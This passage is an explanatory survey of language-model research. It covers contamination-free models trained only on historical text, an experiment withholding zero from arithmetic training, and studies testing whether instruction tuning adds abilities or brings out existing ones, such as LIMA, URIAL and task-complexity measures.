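Some later text also got into the training data, through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. An earlier version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the released one learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. This matters a lot for questions about history, but probably less for the Python test, since a modern preface to an old novel is unlikely to include Python. Still, the researchers' phrase "contamination-free by construction" is too strong. In April 2026 they were training a successor at the level of GPT-3, which they hoped to release that summer. It would be a much better test of whether the slow improvement continues.

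Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, went further back and filtered more strictly. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.2 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes, and made their own tokenizer so that even its vocabulary came from the period. They compared the base model with others on two sets of school science questions and on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses an ending. Random guessing scores about 25% on each.

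| Model | Training text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1700 to 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | Before 1931 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 | Web pages | 1.5 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Barring leaks, neither historical model's training data can have included these tests, rewordings of them or websites full of similar quizzes. Yet talkie did slightly better than GPT-2 on all three tests, though it is a much larger model, and TypewriterLM was clearly above chance on two. The models did have relevant knowledge from old books, which contain schoolbook science and stories with sensible endings. But these results are good evidence that a model can reach GPT-2's modest 2019 level of ability without training on test material.

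Both historical models are far behind Qwen3 4B. Contamination could account for some of that gap, but so could Qwen's cleaner and more plentiful training text and the questions' focus on the modern world. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the knowledge gap between talkie and its modern twin shrank by about half.

### A world without zero

*Nothing from Something* removed a single concept from the training data instead of a whole century. It trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 model on 10,000 sums such as "4+9−8+8=13", none of which had zero as one of the numbers or as the answer. It then tested them on sums that did, such as "2+6+0=8" and "3−3=0". Some of the networks had first trained on web text stripped of arithmetic and mathematical symbols.

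None of the networks learned to handle zero, however good they became at the other sums. Two open models with about a billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Pythia, also failed when the researchers replaced the digits with new symbols so that the models couldn't rely on their earlier training. When the researchers withheld other digits in turn, the networks did best on those in the middle of the range and also did badly on 9. They may have been inferring a missing digit from its neighbours, which is harder at either end of the range.

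When 64 of the 10,000 sums contained zero, a network that had trained on English text got more than 60% of the test right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%. Networks that hadn't trained on English text needed about twice as many examples to do equally well. The English training made the new task easier to learn, but it wasn't enough for the network to do the task with no examples.

The experiment controls exactly what the networks have seen, which no study of a commercial model can do. Their training data included the symbol 0, but only as the last digit of answers such as 10 and 20, so they had never had to add it to anything. The networks were also small and couldn't reason step by step before answering. The examples that helped were training data, so the experiment didn't test whether a much larger model could work out how to add zero from a few sums in its prompt.

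## Does instruction tuning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

OpenAI had suggested that InstructGPT's fairly brief training mostly "unlocked" what GPT-3 could already do. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) generalised this idea as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that later tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with users. On this view, a model that ignores a request to translate before tuning but translates well afterwards had the ability all along. The hypothesis also implies that a small amount of tuning should be enough.

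### A thousand examples

To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with answers. Most came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. The researchers wrote 200 of the examples themselves, in the consistent style of a helpful assistant. They used no reinforcement learning.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65%, though OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size that the researchers had tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

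Training a smaller LLaMA model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples left ChatGPT's ratings of the model's helpfulness about the same. Filtering the examples for quality and style raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

LIMA's training data contained only single questions and answers, so 15 of its 42 replies in longer conversations failed. Adding 30 conversations to the data reduced this to one of 46. Thirty examples are hardly enough to teach a model to hold a conversation from scratch, so this is some of the paper's best evidence that instruction tuning brings out existing abilities.

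The comparisons with other models are less convincing. People still preferred GPT-4's answer more often than not, and a reader may prefer a well-presented answer without checking whether it is correct. Most of the prompts also asked for things like advice, explanations and stories, and LLaMA probably already had the knowledge to answer them.

### A prompt instead of tuning

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had tuned models write answers, then checked how the corresponding base models ranked each token, given the question and the answer up to that point. On average, the base models ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in the top three. Many of the remaining tokens were words like "However" and "Thank", and the differences were largest near the start of an answer. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, similarly finds that tuning sharply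 narrows the range of likely continuations early on.

These percentages make the models look more alike than they are, because the base model is continuing text that the tuned model wrote. After "Thank you for asking! The", an answer fairly clearly comes next. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* compares this to a weak chess engine that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves, though it may still be very hard to work out which of the other moves to change, and how.

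Some of the changes from instruction tuning go beyond style. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models false statements, such as that London is the capital of France, and then asked about the same facts. Instruction-tuned models tended to accept the false statements less often than base models did.

A better test is whether a base model can write a good answer without the tuned model's help. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token prompt that describes a helpful assistant and gives three sample questions with answers. They tried it on 1,000 instructions and had OpenAI models rate the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The table gives the average ratings.

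| Base model | Base model with a simple template | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

For two of the three models, the prompt did slightly better than the developers' own tuning. But Lin and colleagues had written the sample answers in a style they expected people to like, with numbered points and a friendly summary, and a language model used as a judge may also give that style higher scores. They also say that tuning may still be necessary for mathematics, programming and tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI's labellers had preferred InstructGPT to a carefully prompted GPT-3, so prompting doesn't always work as well as tuning.

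### Answers without instructions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the answers from LIMA's training data without the instructions. Separately, they fine-tuned it on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem with a given title. A language model compared each resulting model's responses with those of a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on LIMA's instructions and answers, so a 50% win rate would mean the two were equally good.

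| What the researchers did to Llama-2-7B | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% |
| Tuned it on chess games | 2.1% |
| Tuned it on recipes | 14.6% |
| Tuned it on short Python exercises | 16.9% |
| Tuned it on poems | 22.9% |
| Tuned it on school maths problems | 23.7% |
| Added three hand-written rules, with no training | 24.4% |
| Tuned it on varied answers without instructions | 43.3% |

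Tuning only on answers doesn't show a model which answer belongs to which instruction, so the model must have learned to match them in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues checked this by comparing the probability of an instruction's own answer with that of an answer to another, randomly chosen instruction. The base model gave the instruction's own answer the higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned model. So the base model could already match answers to instructions, but it presumably gave even more probability to text that wasn't an answer, such as another question. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) also trained models only on answers and found that they could process instructions.

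More strangely, a model tuned on a narrow task can still answer unrelated questions. When asked how US states got their names, the model tuned on maths problems gave an ordinary explanation, though it tended to end its answers with four hash signs and a number, as the maths solutions had. The model tuned on chess almost always replied with a chess game, so not every kind of tuning has this effect.

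The three rules changed the base model's next-token probabilities directly. One made the answer more likely to end as it got longer, another penalised repeated tokens, and the last raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 words throughout the answer. Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the rules by hand on practice prompts, so the rules include some information about what a good answer looks like, but they contain no facts and no way of matching an answer to an instruction. However, the model with the rules still lost about three quarters of its comparisons, and many of its answers were coherent but not very good.

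### How much of the instruction matters?

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on the large *Super-NaturalInstructions* task collection, but removed most of the meaning from the instructions. They replaced the task definition with a list of the permitted labels for classification tasks, and deleted the definition for tasks that required written answers. The model did almost as well as one trained and tested with full definitions.

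This is less surprising given that each prompt also contained two correct demonstrations, which could indicate the task without a definition. FLAN, which was tested without demonstrations, had done much worse when tuned without instructions. Kung and Peng separately removed the definitions from Alpaca's prompts, leaving one demonstration, and its ROUGE score on written answers fell from 44.4 to 34.8, so some models do use the definition.

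Before tuning, the T5 model gave a permitted label only 27% of the time on classification tasks and was right 12.8% of the time. After tuning on a single example of each training task, it gave a permitted label 97% of the time and was right 43% of the time. Picking a permitted label at random gets 42.6%, so the first 30 points of improvement could have come entirely from learning the answer format. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, which guessing can't explain.

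### Scores that keep rising with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that most of the supporting evidence came from chatbot conversations, where style matters a lot. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, programming, multi-step questions and instruction following. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

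P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant that depends on the model and task. If b were 4, for example, 16 times as many examples would double the accuracy. A relationship like this has to break down eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it had not levelled off after a few hundred examples.

They also compared two ways of spending the same budget of 1,000 examples on Llama-3-8B. After tuning on LIMA's examples, the model got 14.7% of GSM8K's school maths problems right. After tuning on examples from GSM8K's own training set, it got 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the answers using the LIMA study's prompt, it preferred those of the LIMA-tuned model 84.4% of the time and those of the more accurate model 0.24% of the time. This is a serious problem for the earlier evidence, much of which depends on similar judgements. (On questions that required combining two facts, GPT-4o did prefer the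 more accurate model.)

Raghavendra and colleagues then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Format improved mostly within the first 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as they added more. In another test, they wrote questions about news too recent for the base model's training data. One asked for the father of the singer whose song had the most Spotify streams in 2023. With the relevant news item in the prompt, the base model got 34% right, and a version already tuned on older two-step questions got 71%, although its tuning data contained none of the news.

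Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". Their results refute the idea that a handful of examples is always enough. It is less clear that the models gained new reasoning abilities, because training on more examples could also make a model apply an existing ability more reliably, a possibility they mention themselves. Kojima and colleagues had more than tripled PaLM's score on the same maths test by adding one sentence to the prompt, which can't have taught the model any mathematics.

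### The shortest program for a task

Part of the disagreement comes from the hypothesis itself, which doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a quantity that researchers can at least estimate. They define a task T as a range of possible inputs, with their probabilities, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at a score of δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

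C(T_δ) = min { length of P : score of P ≥ δ }

The conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ) is the same thing for programs that can use a model's weights θ, which don't count towards the length. The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

A program that solves 90% of school maths problems without a language model would presumably be very long, because it would have to include everything needed to understand English and plan a solution. With a good model, it might need only a few lines of code and a prompt. In these terms, the hypothesis is that pretrained models make short programs possible for many useful tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

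Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built many programs and measured their lengths. Some programs gave the model a prompt, some fine-tuned it on a small dataset, and others added a small set of trained weights. The length included the Python script and any data or added weights, but not the standard software libraries. They compressed the prompts and datasets using the model's predictions. A token with probability p then takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits.

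They tested the base versions of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo 3 (7 billion and 32 billion) on GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which checks whether answers obey simple rules such as avoiding commas. On GSM8K, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A 545-byte program raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. In translation, a 499-byte program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU.

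This partly reconciles the two sides. A very short program was enough for most of the largest model's gain on GSM8K, as the hypothesis suggests. Getting the last few points can take far more information, which fits Raghavendra's finding that scores keep rising with more data. Programs much longer than 151 kilobytes hardly improved on 78.4%, so a higher score might take a much longer program still. The hypothesis can therefore seem right or wrong for the same model and task, depending on the target score.

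### What pretraining and post-training each change

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before pretraining, after pretraining and after post-training, which here means instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. With random weights, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo never got above 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever program they tried. After pretraining, its best score was 67.6%. On IFEval, the best score rose from 26.6% to 68.5%. (Even a model that writes nonsense can avoid commas.)

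Pretraining made high scores possible, but sometimes only with long programs. The pretrained Olmo needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score on GSM8K and 3 megabytes on IFEval. SmolLM3 needed about 6 gigabytes on GSM8K, roughly the size of all its weights. After post-training, the models came close to their best scores with programs of about a kilobyte.

Some of this shortening must come from practice, since both models' post-training data included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K also rose from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after it. Post-training may have added an ability, or an undiscovered short program may get 82.8% from the pretrained model. The measurements can't distinguish these possibilities, because they give only upper bounds on the length of the shortest program.

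The researchers also have no good estimate of how long the programs would be without a model, so they can't calculate how much information a model contains. They don't set a length that counts as short either.

A more basic problem with using length to decide whether tuning adds abilities is that even a short program can teach a model something new. The rules of a newly invented game, for example, might fit into 500 bytes, yet a model might be able to play it only after reading them. Length also leaves out the work of finding the program, since a small set of added weights may be the product of training on hundreds of thousands of maths problems. Task complexity is therefore a useful measure of how much information a model still needs, but it doesn't show whether that information teaches the model something new.

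### Base models that have already seen instructions

Comparisons between base and tuned models are also getting harder to interpret, because many developers now put instruction data into pretraining. If a base model has already trained on millions of instructions with answers, a short prompt may bring out what it learned from those. An ability that came from instruction data can then be mistaken for one that came from ordinary pretraining. This is less of a concern for Hewitt and colleagues' results, which include a model whose developers had not deliberately added such data. That model, OLMo-7B, won 43.7% of its comparisons after training on answers alone, almost the same as Llama-2-7B.

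*From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) compares seven base models from three families with their tuned versions on one habit, explaining things by analogy. It uses a difference between developers' practices as an experiment. According to Xu, Google kept instruction data out of Gemma-2's pretraining, while Alibaba mixed it into Qwen-2.5's.

For each model, Xu took the average hidden state on prompts asking for an analogy and subtracted the average on prompts asking for a plain explanation. Adding this vector to the hidden state should make the model use an analogy without being asked. A language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 on analogy quality, fluency and relevance, and Xu took the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

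| Family | Base models with the vector | Tuned models with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) | 1.36 to 1.88 | 3.52 to 3.90 |
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 2.35 | 3.12 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion) | 2.57 to 3.05 | 3.14 to 3.23 |

Xu extracted an analogy vector from every base model, but the vector had little useful effect on the Gemma models. Xu concludes that pretraining creates the vector and that exposure to instructions connects it to the model's behaviour. This would support the superficial alignment hypothesis.

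The gap probably also has a simpler cause. The tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters scored 3.22 on plain prompts with no vector, so most of its lead over the base model comes from answering the question in the first place. The three families also differ in much more than their exposure to instructions. Still, the results show that "base model" can mean quite different things, so a researcher who tests the hypothesis only on Qwen-2.5 could easily overestimate how much a model learns about following instructions from ordinary text.

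### Instruction tuning from old books

A model trained only on old text avoids most of this problem. Apart from some leaks, talkie's pre-1931 training text can't have contained chat logs or instruction datasets. Levine and colleagues turned the base model into a conversation partner without modern chat transcripts or instruction-tuning data. They reportedly tuned it on examples drawn from sources such as etiquette manuals and encyclopedias, then used feedback from a modern model.

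Such books are a sensible substitute because an encyclopedia entry is close to an answer to "What is this?" and an etiquette manual explains what to do in a given situation. If talkie can answer a wide range of requests after training on these books, a model doesn't need to have seen modern chats in pretraining to become an assistant. In that case, talkie's ability to match requests with suitable answers would have to come from old prose and the tuning examples.

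Feedback from a modern model makes this harder to judge, because that model was trained on the web and on instruction data. Talkie could pick up a modern idea of a good answer from the feedback, much as Alpaca did from answers written by text-davinci-003. If the modern model only rated talkie's answers, it is less likely to have supplied much knowledge, since a rating contains far less information than a written answer. Comparing talkie's answers before and after the feedback would show how much the old books had achieved by themselves. Testing the base model with a URIAL-style prompt in 1920s language would show how much it could do without tuning.
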